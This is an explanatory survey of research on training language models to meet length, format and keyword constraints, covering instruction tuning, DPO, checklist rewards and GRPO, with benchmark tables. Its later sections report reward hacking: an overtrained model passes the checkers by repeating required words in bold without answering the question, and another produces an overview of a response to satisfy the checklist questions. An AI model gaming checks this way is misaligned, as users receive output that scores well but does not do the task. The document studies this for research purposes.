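In *Bounding the Capabilities of Large Language Models in Open Text Generation*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran one of the first systematic tests of constraints on length, format and style. They wrote 288 prompts and collected ten responses to each. They call their main model "GPT-3", but it was text-davinci-002, which Wang and colleagues list among the instruction-tuned versions. The results therefore show which problems remained after early instruction tuning rather than how the original GPT-3 behaved.

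To test length control, Lu and colleagues asked the model for five, ten or twenty words, sentences or paragraphs about subjects such as love or cats. It missed the exact number 46% of the time when asked for five, 78% for ten and every time for twenty, though many responses were close to the target. With a differently worded prompt, the model ignored the requested unit in 10% to 32% of cases, for example by not writing in separate paragraphs.

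Vaguer requests gave mixed results. Responses to "long" prompts were typically longer than responses to "short" ones, but the two ranges overlapped for about 20% of responses. Emails nearly always had the right format, though a tenth lacked a signature. Academic papers rarely had any sections at all. When asked for a Python program that plays the card game war, the model listed the steps of the game without writing any code in nine out of ten responses.

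For style, paid raters scored how well each response fitted the prompt, from −2 to 2. Optimistic passages averaged 1.58, but humorous ones averaged −0.11 and satirical ones −0.8. The model tended to write about a difficult style instead of writing in it. A request for a comedy about two lovers produced a story in which both secretly want to be comedians, and a passage meant to make the reader angry explained that love can cause anger. The raters agreed with each other only weakly (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement), so small differences between these averages aren't reliable.

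Lu and colleagues also ran a small trial with three large models that had no instruction tuning, OPT, BLOOM and GLM. Respectively, 53%, 71% and 57% of their responses were useless, for instance because they repeated the prompt, while none from the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 were. The models also differed in their pretraining data and in the output length allowed, so tuning may not explain the whole difference, but the result fits what Wang and colleagues saw when they tuned a single model. After tuning, the typical failure changed from no answer to an answer with the wrong length or style.

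### Keywords were easy and positions were hard

By 2023, OpenAI's models could nearly always include a given word but often put it in the wrong place. In one example from *Limits for Learning with Language Models* (2023), ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 each had to write five sentences ending in "house". All ten sentences contained the word, but only three ended with it, two of ChatGPT's and one of GPT-3.5's.

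In October 2023, Chen and Wan measured the same difference on a larger scale in *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Constrained Text Generation for Large Language Models*. They tested each kind of constraint separately and checked the responses with a program. They ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 once each at temperature 0, where the model always chooses the most probable token. They ran Llama 2 13B Chat, a smaller open model from Meta, five times with ordinary sampling and averaged the results.

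| Share of responses that met the constraint, 2023 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 13B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence contains every given keyword | 94.9% | 97.3% | 84.2% |
| One given word comes before another | 91.4% | 92.3% | 51.3% |
| Two given words have a given grammatical relation | 47.0% | 49.5% | 35.5% |
| Given word appears in a given sentence of a story | 37.1% | 72.4% | 37.2% |
| Sentence has an exact number of words | 33.8% | 50.8% | 6.1% |
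| Paragraph has an exact number of sentences | 33.4% | 28.5% | 29.6% |

The keyword requests are a simple case of compound constraints, since each sentence must contain every word on a list. GPT-3.5 included 98.69% of the individual keywords. The paper's sample requests list four or five words. If misses were independent, that rate would produce complete sentences 94.9% of the time for four words and 93.6% for five. The measured rate of complete sentences was 94.86%. The pᵏ formula works well here, although this is a weak test of it because misses were so rare.

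The errors in counts and positions were mostly small. GPT-3.5's sentences were off by 1.14 words on average and GPT-4's by 0.60. In the story task, about half of GPT-3.5's misses put the word one sentence too early or too late. Instruction tuning would tend to produce errors like these because its loss barely penalises near misses, but a general difficulty with counting would too. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

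GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 at placing a word in a specified sentence of a story, nearly doubling the success rate. But it was slightly worse than GPT-3.5 at writing an exact number of sentences, and no better than the much smaller Llama model, which is evidence against Chen and Wan's suggestion that better reasoning may have helped it count sentences. The test also checks only that the word appears in the specified sentence. A model that used "cat" in every sentence would pass whichever sentence was specified, so GPT-4 may have done better partly by using the word more often.

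Chen and Wan then had the open models count the words in sentences the models had written. Llama 2 13B Chat's counts had a correlation of 0.998 with the true counts, though a correlation can be this high even if every count is off by one. The correlation between the requested and actual lengths of its sentences was only 0.80, and the model wrote exactly the requested number of words 6.1% of the time. These results suggest that counting the words in a finished sentence was easier for the model than planning one to a set length.

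### Whether better data can replace more data

If a model learns to meet constraints from examples that meet them, a small set of excellent examples might work better than a large, uneven one. Some evidence supports this for general quality. When Wang and colleagues tuned a model on more of their generated instructions, its human ratings almost stopped improving after about 16,000 instructions. Replacing the responses in the set with better ones from a stronger model, text-davinci-003, raised the tuned model's results by 10 percentage points.

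The evidence on constraints suggests the opposite. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (Guangzeng Han and Xiaolei Huang, April 2026) tested the idea with two public datasets and two small pretrained models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Five selection methods each picked the supposedly best 10% of a dataset. Han and Huang's own method scores an example highly if placing it in the prompt makes good responses to related requests easier for the model to predict.

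GPT-4.1-mini rated the general quality of responses higher when models were tuned on Han and Huang's selected data than when they were tuned on the full dataset. For Llama 3.1 8B and the Alpaca-GPT4 dataset, the selection's win rate was 21.5 percentage points higher than its loss rate. On IFEval, however, models tuned on the full dataset did better in every case.

| IFEval, average of the four scores | Full dataset | Five selections of 10% |
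|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 48.8% | 34.1–42.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WizardLM | about 53% | 49.1–52.1% |
| Mistral 7B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 41.7% | 32.8–38.4% |
| Mistral 7B, WizardLM | 50.9% | 47.8–48.5% |

Han and Huang conclude that instruction following depends more on the amount and coverage of data than on its quality, but their experiment doesn't quite establish this. All the models went through their data three times, so those with a tenth of the examples also had a tenth of the training steps. The IFEval comparison didn't include a model trained on a random 10% of the data, which would have shown how much of the loss came from the smaller size and how much from the choice of examples. The selection methods favoured examples that were difficult, high in general quality or helpful as demonstrations, and none checked whether a response met its constraints. They could easily have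 dropped some of the plain requests for a format or a length.

The choice of dataset also mattered more than its size. With both models, every 10% selection from WizardLM beat the whole of Alpaca-GPT4 on IFEval. WizardLM's prompts were rewritten from simple ones into harder ones with several steps, so its examples probably contain more requirements per request. If so, training on many examples with several requirements each helps, and a method that picked examples by checking those requirements might do better than any of the five selection methods.

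## What preference training added

Instruction tuning trains a model only on good responses, so it never contrasts a response that stays within a word limit with a similar one that exceeds it. Preference training provides that contrast by comparing responses to the same request. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained partly on human preferences, followed constraints more often than GPT-3. For a later model that already followed instructions well, training on comparisons of general quality lowered strict compliance, but using comparisons built around the constraints kept or raised it.

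### From comparisons to a trained model

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. They used the pairs to train a reward model, a language model that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a request x and a response y. If y⁺ is the response the contractor preferred and y⁻ the other one, the loss for a pair is:

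loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between the two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers y⁺. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%, and if the reward for y⁺ is higher by 1, it is about 73%.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the reward model supplies the scores, and training maximizes the average of:

r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

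Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, and π₀(y | x) is the probability under the instruction-tuned model it started from. The second term penalizes the model for drifting from that starting point, which makes it harder to exploit errors in the reward model. The final version of InstructGPT added a term that rewarded predicting ordinary pretraining text, because the model had begun to do worse on some standard language tests.

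Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model. It starts from the fact that the objective above has a known solution:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Solving this for the reward gives β · log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the request. Both responses in a pair answer the same request, so that term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the result into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself:

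loss = −log σ(β · log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β · log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)))

Training lowers this loss by making the preferred response more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the starting model. DPO is simpler than the two-stage procedure and takes less compute. Developers of open models have used it widely, for example as the middle stage in training Tülu 3.

### Why one overall preference is a weak signal

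Suppose a user asks why the sea is salty and wants at most 50 words. Response A is correct, a little dry and 46 words long. Response B has a vivid example and is 70 words long. A rater who doesn't count the words, or doesn't much mind the extra 20, will choose B, and both procedures will make the model more likely to break the limit.

Training can favour a response much more strongly than raters do. If the vivid example adds 1 to the reward and keeping to the limit adds 0.5, B's reward is 0.5 higher, and 62% of raters would choose it. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of B over A by exp(0.5 / β). Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02, which makes that factor e²⁵, or about 70 billion. Real training runs stop well before the optimum, but they move towards it, so the model can end up almost always giving the kind of response that only a modest majority of raters prefer.

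Even when the rater picks A, the label doesn't record why. A differs from B in length, tone, content and wording, and DPO raises the probability of all of A's tokens together. To learn that the word limit mattered, the model needs many pairs in which the preferred response tends to meet the limit and the other differences average out. The labels are also noisy: InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, and its reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by contractors whose labels weren't in the training data.

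A model judge that gives one overall score has a similar problem. In an example from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), a user asked for a short Spanish translation, and the judge gave 100 out of 100 to both a correct translation and a garbled string in several languages. When the same judge scored them against separate requirements, the correct translation got 95 and the garbled string got 0.

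### What InstructGPT's raters recorded

Contractors evaluating InstructGPT rated the overall quality of each response and answered yes/no questions about it, including whether it satisfied the constraint in the instruction. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT satisfied such constraints, for example "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less", more often than GPT-3. They chart the rates by training stage, pooling three model sizes, but they don't state in the text how large the gain was or how much of it came from each stage.

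The text ranks the stages by overall preference, with the preference-trained model first, the instruction-tuned model second and GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt third. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the largest instruction-tuned model in 73.4% of direct comparisons. Preference training therefore improved general quality considerably, but raters can prefer a response for reasons unrelated to whether it follows the prompt's constraints.

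Each response also got only a single yes or no on the constraint question, so the answers can't show whether a response to a request with three constraints missed one or all of them. Ouyang and colleagues noted from their own use of the model that it did worse when an instruction contained several explicit constraints, such as a request for a list of ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. It also struggled with single constraints that are hard for language models, such as summarizing a text in a set number of sentences. The researchers didn't measure either effect.

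### Longer and more formatted answers

Raters and model judges often favour long answers with headings, lists and bold type, which can look more thorough than a short plain paragraph. Preference training can turn such preferences into a model's default style. InstructGPT, for example, tended to hedge. When a user asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it listed factors such as the cannonball's size and its distance from the pumpkin, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect the model hedged partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims.

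AlpacaEval provides a measure of the bias towards length. A model judge compares each answer with one from a reference model. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 wins 22.1% of these comparisons, but 35.3% after a statistical correction for length. The 13-point difference suggests that the judge marked GPT-4 down for being brief.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* used DPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The paper compared five ways of choosing the better response to each prompt. Four were based on general quality, as measured by the reward model Skywork, the reward model ArmoRM, the average of a judge's ratings of four broad qualities (the UltraFeedback method), or a judge's single overall score. The fifth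 used checklists of requirements.

| Basis for choosing the better response | IFEval all-pass rate, strict | IFEval all-pass rate, loose | AlpacaEval win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 72.5% | 75.0% | 33.5% | 36.2% |
| Skywork | 68.0% | 75.8% | 44.8% | 41.5% |
| ArmoRM | 70.2% | 73.8% | 37.6% | 38.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 69.1% | 71.5% | 33.7% | 38.7% |
| Single overall score | 68.9% | 73.0% | 28.8% | 33.4% |
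| Checklists | 72.6% | 77.3% | 36.2% | 37.1% |

All four general signals lowered the strict IFEval score, by 2.3 to 4.5 points. Skywork lowered it the most but produced by far the largest gain on AlpacaEval. Correcting for length reduces that gain from 11.3 points to 5.3, which suggests that it came partly from longer responses.

The gap between strict and loose scoring suggests that some responses contained bold type or extra lines at the start or end. About 14 of IFEval's 541 responses passed only under the loose rule before DPO, compared with about 42 with Skywork. The model seems to have met the constraints about as often as before but added more material that a strict check rejects. A user who wants text to paste into a form would notice the difference.

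The evidence is mixed. On Arena-Hard, which also uses a model as judge, correcting for style increased the gains from all five versions. Some of the lost compliance may also come from the WildChat prompts. Further instruction tuning on these prompts, with responses from a much larger Qwen model, lowered the strict IFEval score to 64.1%, a larger drop than with any kind of DPO.

A bias towards length and formatting helps a model satisfy constraints such as "at least 300 words" or "use headings", but makes it harder to keep to an upper word limit, a ban on bold type or an exact number of paragraphs. The bias's effect on a test score therefore depends on the mix of constraints in the test.

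### Choosing responses with a checklist

Checklists score responses separately on each requirement when they are compared. To write the checklists, the researchers first had four small Qwen models answer each of 130,000 WildChat requests, which produced responses of uneven quality. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model then wrote yes/no questions about the ways a response could fail and gave each a weight from 0 to 100.

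For training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated two responses to each request. The larger model scored each response on each question 25 times, from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged these scores. When a program could check the requirement exactly, they averaged its result (0 or 100) with the larger model's score. The response with the higher weighted average across questions was labeled preferred. They kept only the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one question, because a model learns little from comparing nearly identical responses.

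In the example about the sea, suppose the checklist has three equally weighted questions, about the explanation, the word limit and the fit to the request. Response A scores 85, 100 and 90, for an average of about 92. Response B scores 95 on both explanation and fit. On the word limit, the program gives B 0 and an inattentive judge gives it 40, which average to 20 and bring its overall score to 70. The label now favours A, which obeys the limit.

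That protection weakens as the checklist grows. With ten equally weighted questions, a complete miss on one lowers the overall score by 10 points, and B could make that up by scoring 12 points higher on each of the other nine. Because the method averages scores across requirements, a response that breaks one can still win.

Checklist training raised the loose IFEval score by 2.3 points but the strict score by only 0.1, which is one more passing response out of 541. On InFoBench, the share of criteria met rose from 78.1% to 84.1%. This gain may be larger partly because InFoBench resembles the training signal, since both use a model to answer yes/no questions about the response.

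The quality of the checklist also matters. When the larger model wrote the questions from the request alone, without seeing any flawed responses, the strict IFEval score fell to 69.5%, no better than with the general signals. In early experiments, the trained model sometimes wrote an overview of the response it was supposed to give, apparently because this satisfied the questions, so the researchers added a question to every checklist about whether the response directly addressed the request.

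### Changing one constraint at a time

*Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* makes the preferred response depend on the exact wording of a constraint. Its method, CRPL, uses a strong model, DeepSeek V3.1, to break each request into constraints that a program can check and then rewrite one of them. The rewritten request can allow more responses than the original, fewer, a partly overlapping set or an entirely different set.

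If the original request sets a limit of at most 50 words, a partly overlapping version would be "between 40 and 80 words". A 30-word response satisfies only the original, a 70-word response only the rewritten version, and a 45-word response both. Training teaches the model to prefer the 30-word and 45-word responses to the 70-word one under the original request, and the 45-word and 70-word responses to the 30-word one under the rewritten request. Always writing more, or always writing less, would improve the results on some pairs and worsen them on others, so the model has to use the number in the request.

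CRPL also requires a preferred response to pass every check, whereas the checklist method uses an average. DeepSeek V3.1 writes a separate program for each constraint, and CRPL keeps the program only if it gets at least five of six test cases right. Compared with IFEval's official checkers on 108 responses, these programs wrongly rejected 15 and wrongly accepted none. A model judge made 33 errors, including four wrong acceptances.

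The researchers trained two small open models with DPO on 12,000 pairs each time, using either IFEval prompts or prompts from IFBench's training set.

| All-pass rate after DPO with CRPL pairs | IFEval (108 prompts, strict) | IFBench (strict) | FollowBench (GPT-4o-mini as judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before | 71.2% | 26.5% | 50.9% |
| Trained on IFEval prompts | 90.7% | 32.0% | 55.4% |
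| Trained on IFBench prompts | 82.2% | 34.9% | 57.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, before | 80.6% | 22.5% | 51.5% |
| Trained on IFEval prompts | 88.0% | 36.4% | 55.1% |
| Trained on IFBench prompts | 88.7% | 34.4% | 57.2% |

Qwen's 90.7% is the most striking figure but the least general, because the researchers trained the model on 433 of IFEval's 541 prompts and tested it on the other 108, which had the same kinds of constraint. When trained on IFBench prompts instead, it reached 82.2%, a gain of 11 points rather than 19.5. On four kinds of IFEval requests rewritten with altered constraints, the model trained on IFEval prompts scored between 62.5% and 68.8%. This was an average of 13.5 points above the untrained model, but far below 90.7%.

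Much of the gain on IFEval also depends on using a stronger model, DeepSeek V3.1, to write the training responses. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote its own, its IFEval score rose only to 76.9%. But a stronger model's responses weren't enough on their own. A simpler method that paired passing responses from DeepSeek V3.1 with failing ones from Qwen raised the IFEval score to 75.7% but lowered IFBench to 24.8% and FollowBench to 46.2%. The two models' responses differ in style as well as compliance, so the training may have taught Qwen to imitate DeepSeek's style more than to follow constraints.

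### Whether the gains hold with more constraints

FollowBench is the best of these tests for this question, with up to five constraints per prompt. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* reports how often models met every constraint in a prompt, separately for each number of constraints.

| FollowBench all-pass rate, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
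| No DPO | 87.4% | 80.6% | 72.3% | 62.2% | 54.4% |
| DPO with checklists | 88.6% | 85.2% | 75.8% | 65.1% | 61.8% |
| DPO with Skywork | 79.6% | 81.1% | 67.4% | 62.9% | 56.5% |
| DPO with ArmoRM | 86.4% | 82.9% | 69.0% | 63.9% | 49.7% |

Checklist training produces its largest gain, 7.4 points, on prompts with five constraints, but those prompts also had more failures to fix. As a share of the failures before training, the gain ranges from 8% to 24%, with no clear trend as the number of constraints grows. By that measure, the training helps with longer lists about as much as with shorter ones. Even after training, the all-pass rate falls by nearly 27 points between one constraint and five.

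At five constraints, the per-constraint rate rose by only 2 points, from 79.0% to 81.0%. If the average failed response had still missed as many constraints as before, the all-pass rate would have risen by about 4 points. It rose by more than that because the misses were concentrated in fewer responses, which helps users who need every constraint met in the same response.

These figures come from a small and fairly uniform set of prompts. The reported averages match the mean of four FollowBench categories that each use only one kind of constraint, such as format or style. Together, those categories have about 107 prompts for each number of constraints, so 7.4 points is roughly eight responses. They exclude prompts that mix kinds of constraint, such as a word limit with a required tone.

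CRPL's main results pool prompts with different numbers of constraints, so they show an improvement on FollowBench but not how it varied with the number of constraints. They also don't show whether CRPL or the checklist method is better, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 71.4% on FollowBench before training in the checklist experiments and 50.9% in the CRPL experiments, a difference larger than any gain from either method.

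Preference training with checklists improved the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B less than instruction tuning did. On FollowBench prompts with five constraints, preference training raised the share of responses that met every constraint from 19.5% to 28.3%, while instruction tuning on WildChat conversations raised it to 40.3%.

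## Rewards computed by checking constraints

Programs can compute rewards by checking whether each response meets its constraints, whereas preference training relies on comparisons between responses. In 2025, training with these computed rewards raised one small open model's IFEval score from 81% to 92%. The model still failed more than half the prompts with types of constraints it hadn't trained on, and it sometimes passed the checks with text that didn't answer the request.

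### One round of training

Pyatkin and colleagues start with a request from an instruction-tuning dataset, such as one to explain why the sea is salty. A program then adds randomly chosen constraints, for example exactly three paragraphs, at most 60 words and no use of "mineral". It uses a list of conflicts to avoid combining constraints that contradict each other.

The model then writes 16 responses to the same request, picking each token at random according to the token's probability. The responses therefore differ, and some may meet all three constraints while others miss one or two. Programs check each constraint and turn the results into one reward per response. Training makes responses with higher rewards more probable and those with lower rewards less probable. Pyatkin and colleagues typically ran 2,000 such steps, which took about a day on eight graphics processors.

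"Better" here means better than the rest of the group. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Ren, He and colleagues (2026), in *SEIF*, write the result, the advantage A of response i in a group of G, as:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

The update maximizes the average over the group of:

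min(ρᵢ · Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ) − β · KL

Here ρᵢ is the response's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip function limits how much the model can change in one round. If the advantage is positive, making the response more probable no longer increases the objective once ρᵢ reaches 1 + ε, and if it is negative, making the response less probable no longer does so once ρᵢ falls to 1 − ε. The KL term, weighted by β, penalizes drift from a fixed reference model, as in InstructGPT's training.

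### Partial credit or all or nothing

Suppose the four responses in a group meet three, two, two and one of three constraints. A fractional reward is the share of constraints a response meets, and an all-or-nothing reward is 1 if the response meets all of them and 0 otherwise.

| Constraints met | Fractional reward | Advantage | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 | +1.41 | 1 | +1.73 |
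| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.33 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.58 |

The fractional reward trains the model to write more like the complete response and less like the one that missed two constraints, while the responses that missed one have no effect. The all-or-nothing reward penalizes all three incomplete responses equally, so it doesn't train the model to prefer missing one constraint to missing two.

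The difference matters most when no response meets every constraint. If two of the four responses meet two constraints and the other two meet one, the fractional reward gives the first pair advantages of +1 and the second pair −1. The all-or-nothing reward is 0 for all four, so the model learns nothing from the group. This would happen often with long lists of constraints. A model with an all-pass rate of 5% on a request has a 44% chance of producing no response that meets every constraint in 16 attempts.

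The fractional reward has a different weakness. Its average over many responses equals the per-constraint rate, so fixing one of a response's three misses adds as much reward as fixing another response's only miss, even though only the second fix raises the all-pass rate.

If all constraints carry equal weight, the summed reward that Pyatkin and colleagues use gives the same advantages as the fraction of constraints met, because every response in a group is checked against the same list. Ren and colleagues use the fraction itself, and Wei and colleagues use the all-or-nothing reward. *VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses a compromise, with half the reward for meeting all the constraints a program can check and half for meeting all the rest. These experiments also differ in their models and data, so their scores don't show which reward works best.

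### Tülu 3, stage by stage

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest public record of what each training stage added. The researchers trained pretrained Llama 3.1 models of three sizes with instruction tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, and published scores for each stage. The last stage used PPO, which is older than GRPO and trains a second model to predict rewards, whereas GRPO compares responses within a group. A response earned 10 points if it passed the checker and 0 if it didn't.

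They also wrote a separate test, IFEval-OOD, with 52 constraints that IFEval lacks, and didn't look at its scores while developing the models.

| All-pass rate, loose scoring, 2024 | After instruction tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, 8B | 72.8% | 81.1% | 82.4% |
| IFEval, 70B | 82.1% | 82.6% | 83.2% |
| IFEval, 405B (last stage on mathematics only) | 82.4% | 85.0% | 86.0% |
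| IFEval-OOD, 8B | 17.6% | 23.9% | 24.3% |
| IFEval-OOD, 70B | 26.8% | 26.4% | 27.8% |

The constraint checks added little in these runs. The last stage raised the IFEval score by 1.3 points for the 8B model and 0.6 for the 70B model, or about seven and three more of the 541 prompts. Lambert and colleagues also chose the final 8B version partly for its IFEval score, which would slightly inflate its result.

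Some of these small gains at 8B and 70B could have come from the mathematics problems that made up half of the training prompts. For the 405B model, the researchers used only mathematics problems in the last stage of training, because early runs had shown little benefit from the constraint data at that size. Its IFEval score still rose by 1.0 point. Wei and colleagues later saw a larger effect in two small models that had not been through instruction tuning. Rewarding only correct mathematical answers raised their average success on IFEval by 6.5 and 7.9 points.

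The earlier training stages had also covered IFEval's constraints. The instruction-tuning data included nearly 30,000 generated requests covering all 25 of IFEval's constraint types, and the DPO data added tens of thousands more. When Lambert and colleagues instruction-tuned an 8B model without any such generated data, which also included mathematics and code, its IFEval score fell by about 19 points, from 72.8% to 53.6%. Its score on IFEval-OOD, which tests unfamiliar constraints, hardly changed, going from 17.6% to 18.0%.

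Tülu 3 therefore shows the effect of each training method more clearly than the effect of what the methods trained on. DPO brought the largest gain at 8B and also raised the score on new constraints by 6.3 points. The small gain from the last stage doesn't show that constraint rewards are weak, because two earlier stages had already used the same 25 constraint types. Some of the 8B trial runs reached 84.8% on IFEval, but the researchers didn't choose them because they tended to do worse on other skills.

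### Familiar and new kinds of constraint

Pyatkin and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Tülu 3, took its 8B model after DPO and trained it on constraints alone. Most of their experiments used between 60,000 and 100,000 constraint prompts, up from about 15,000. They attached several constraints to each prompt and trained on 29 new constraint types as well as the 25 from IFEval. IFBench tests 58 other types, some from language model users and some from the researchers. One requires the text to contain two statements for every question.

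| Tülu 3 8B, all-pass rate | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| After DPO | 81.1% | 25.5% |
| After DPO and constraint rewards | 92.2% | 44.6% |

The 11-point gain on IFEval is more than eight times the gain from Tülu 3's own last stage, which had the same kind of starting point. The training removed 59% of the failures on IFEval and 26% of those on IFBench. It therefore taught the model something beyond the rules it had practised, but familiar rules remained much easier. (The paper's introduction gives 45.9% for IFBench instead of 44.6%.) These results are for a small model from 2025 and don't show how the models released in 2026 perform on IFBench.

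Progress on the new constraint types in IFBench was uneven. Compliance with constraints on individual words rose from 7.0% to 48.1%, and with formatting constraints from 35.2% to 64.3%. Counting improved only from 45.3% to 53.1%, and sentence constraints were still at 36.7% after training. The new training types were designed to cover general skills that IFBench also tests, such as copying, counting and formatting. The model had therefore practised many of the same families of constraints, although the specific rules in IFBench were new.

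The researchers varied the maximum number of constraints per training prompt from one to six and found that five or six gave better results than three, although no prompt in either test has more than three. The model may benefit from learning to satisfy constraints jointly. It may also get more practice, because prompts with one to six constraints have 3.5 times as many on average as single-constraint prompts, if each number is equally likely.

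The values in the constraints also mattered. In one experiment, training prompts set sentence limits between 20 and 40, while test prompts set them between 1 and 20. Models trained on ranges separate from the test's consistently did worse than models trained on the test's own range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test values did as well as those trained on the test's range, and often better. This suggests that a model may not fully learn to apply the number in a request, even when it has been trained on that type of constraint.

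Leaving whole categories of constraints out of training showed that some depend on direct training more than others. The IFEval score fell the most without length or keyword constraints and barely changed without constraints on letter case or simple formats.

Pyatkin and colleagues also compared GRPO with DPO, using the same prompts and checkers. For DPO, they collected responses from five models and paired a response that met every constraint with one that did not.

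| All-pass rate, strict | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, starting after instruction tuning | 76.9% | 85.8% |
| IFEval, starting after DPO | 79.7% | 89.7% |
| IFBench, starting after instruction tuning | 25.2% | 28.6% |
| IFBench, starting after DPO | 29.3% | 30.6% |

GRPO beat DPO by 9 to 10 points on the familiar constraints but by only 1 to 3 on the new ones. Much of its advantage may come from having more usable examples. DPO pairs need a response that meets every constraint, and only 6% to 26% of each model's responses did. Those responses came mostly from easy prompts. Among the prompts that models got completely right, 54% had one constraint and 2% had five. GRPO sums the reward across constraints, so it can also compare responses that meet only some of a hard prompt's constraints.

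### Passing the checks without answering the request

One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit. The response had to contain at least 972 words, five uses of "interview", four other keywords and at least six highlighted passages. An overtrained model repeated the required words in bold over and over without attempting the calculation, and a program that counts words and highlights would still give that response a high score.

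Most of the damage from this training is less obvious. Pyatkin and colleagues removed the constraints from the test prompts and had GPT-4.1 judge how well the responses answered the rest. It gave the model's responses higher scores before constraint training than after. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval also fell from 33.5% to 21.3%, while its scores on knowledge and mathematics tests fell by only one or two points.

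Training a pretrained model on constraints alone produced a more extreme result. Qwen2.5-7B, with no instruction tuning, reached 53.7% on IFBench, well above the trained Tülu model. But it won only 1.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval and solved 15.3% of the primary-school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the low scores to the lack of instruction tuning.

As a remedy, they added a general reward model to the checks. If V is the reward from the checkers and S is the reward model's score for the response, the final reward F is:

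- F = V + 1 if V is above 0 and S is above 7
- F = V − 0.5 if V is above 0 and S is 7 or less
- F = V if V is 0 or less

A response that meets no constraint gets no bonus, however well it reads. But with the bonus, a good response can score higher than a poor one that meets more constraints. If each constraint is worth 1, a good response that meets one gets 2, while a poor response that meets two gets 1.5.

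| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After DPO | 81.1% | 25.5% | 33.5% |
| Constraint rewards only | 92.2% | 44.6% | 21.3% |
| Constraint rewards and reward model | 86.1% | 30% | 31.6% |

The combination restored most of the lost answer quality but kept less than half of the gain on IFEval and about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. Part of the difference may come from shorter training, since the combined version ran for 1,100 steps with eight responses per prompt instead of the usual 2,000 steps and 16 responses.

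A larger β, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, also limits the damage. Lambert and colleagues found that models that drifted further during this kind of training usually had lower average scores across all tests. But a model that has to stay close to its starting point can't learn much about constraints. When they added a reward model's score to the checks on mathematics problems, the results were noisier than with the checks alone.

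### Adding a judge to the checks

The reward model in that remedy scores overall quality. VerIF, a method by Peng and colleagues, instead checks the individual constraints, some with programs and the rest with a model judge, as ComplexBench does for scoring.

The training requests were built backwards from existing responses. A language model read each response and wrote down constraints that it already satisfied, such as its style, and a script added a length constraint based on its actual length. Every request should therefore have at least one good response, which randomly combined constraints can't guarantee. The 22,000 requests have an average of 6.2 constraints each, and about 78% of the constraints need a model to judge them. A program checks length, format and keywords, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, checks all the other constraints in a single pass.

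Peng and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B with this full reward and with parts of it removed. CFBench, in the last column, covers many types of constraints, and Multi-IF consists of conversations in several languages.

| Basis of the reward | IFEval, strict all-pass rate | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench, all-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 68.4% | 40.3% | 63.0% |
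| Programs only, other constraints ignored | 74.7% | 46.0% | 59.0% |
| Judge only, checkable constraints ignored | 76.2% | 52.0% | 73.0% |
| Judge for all constraints | 81.7% | 51.2% | 70.0% |
| Programs and judge | 84.5% | 54.0% | 72.0% |

When programs alone checked the constraints, the model's CFBench score fell below its starting level. Programs covered only about a fifth of the constraints in each request, so the model lost no reward by neglecting the rest. This is a milder form of the failure in the flower shop example. Having the model judge check all the constraints worked surprisingly well, but rewards rose faster during training than with the other methods, and Peng and colleagues suspect that a model judge may be easier to exploit.

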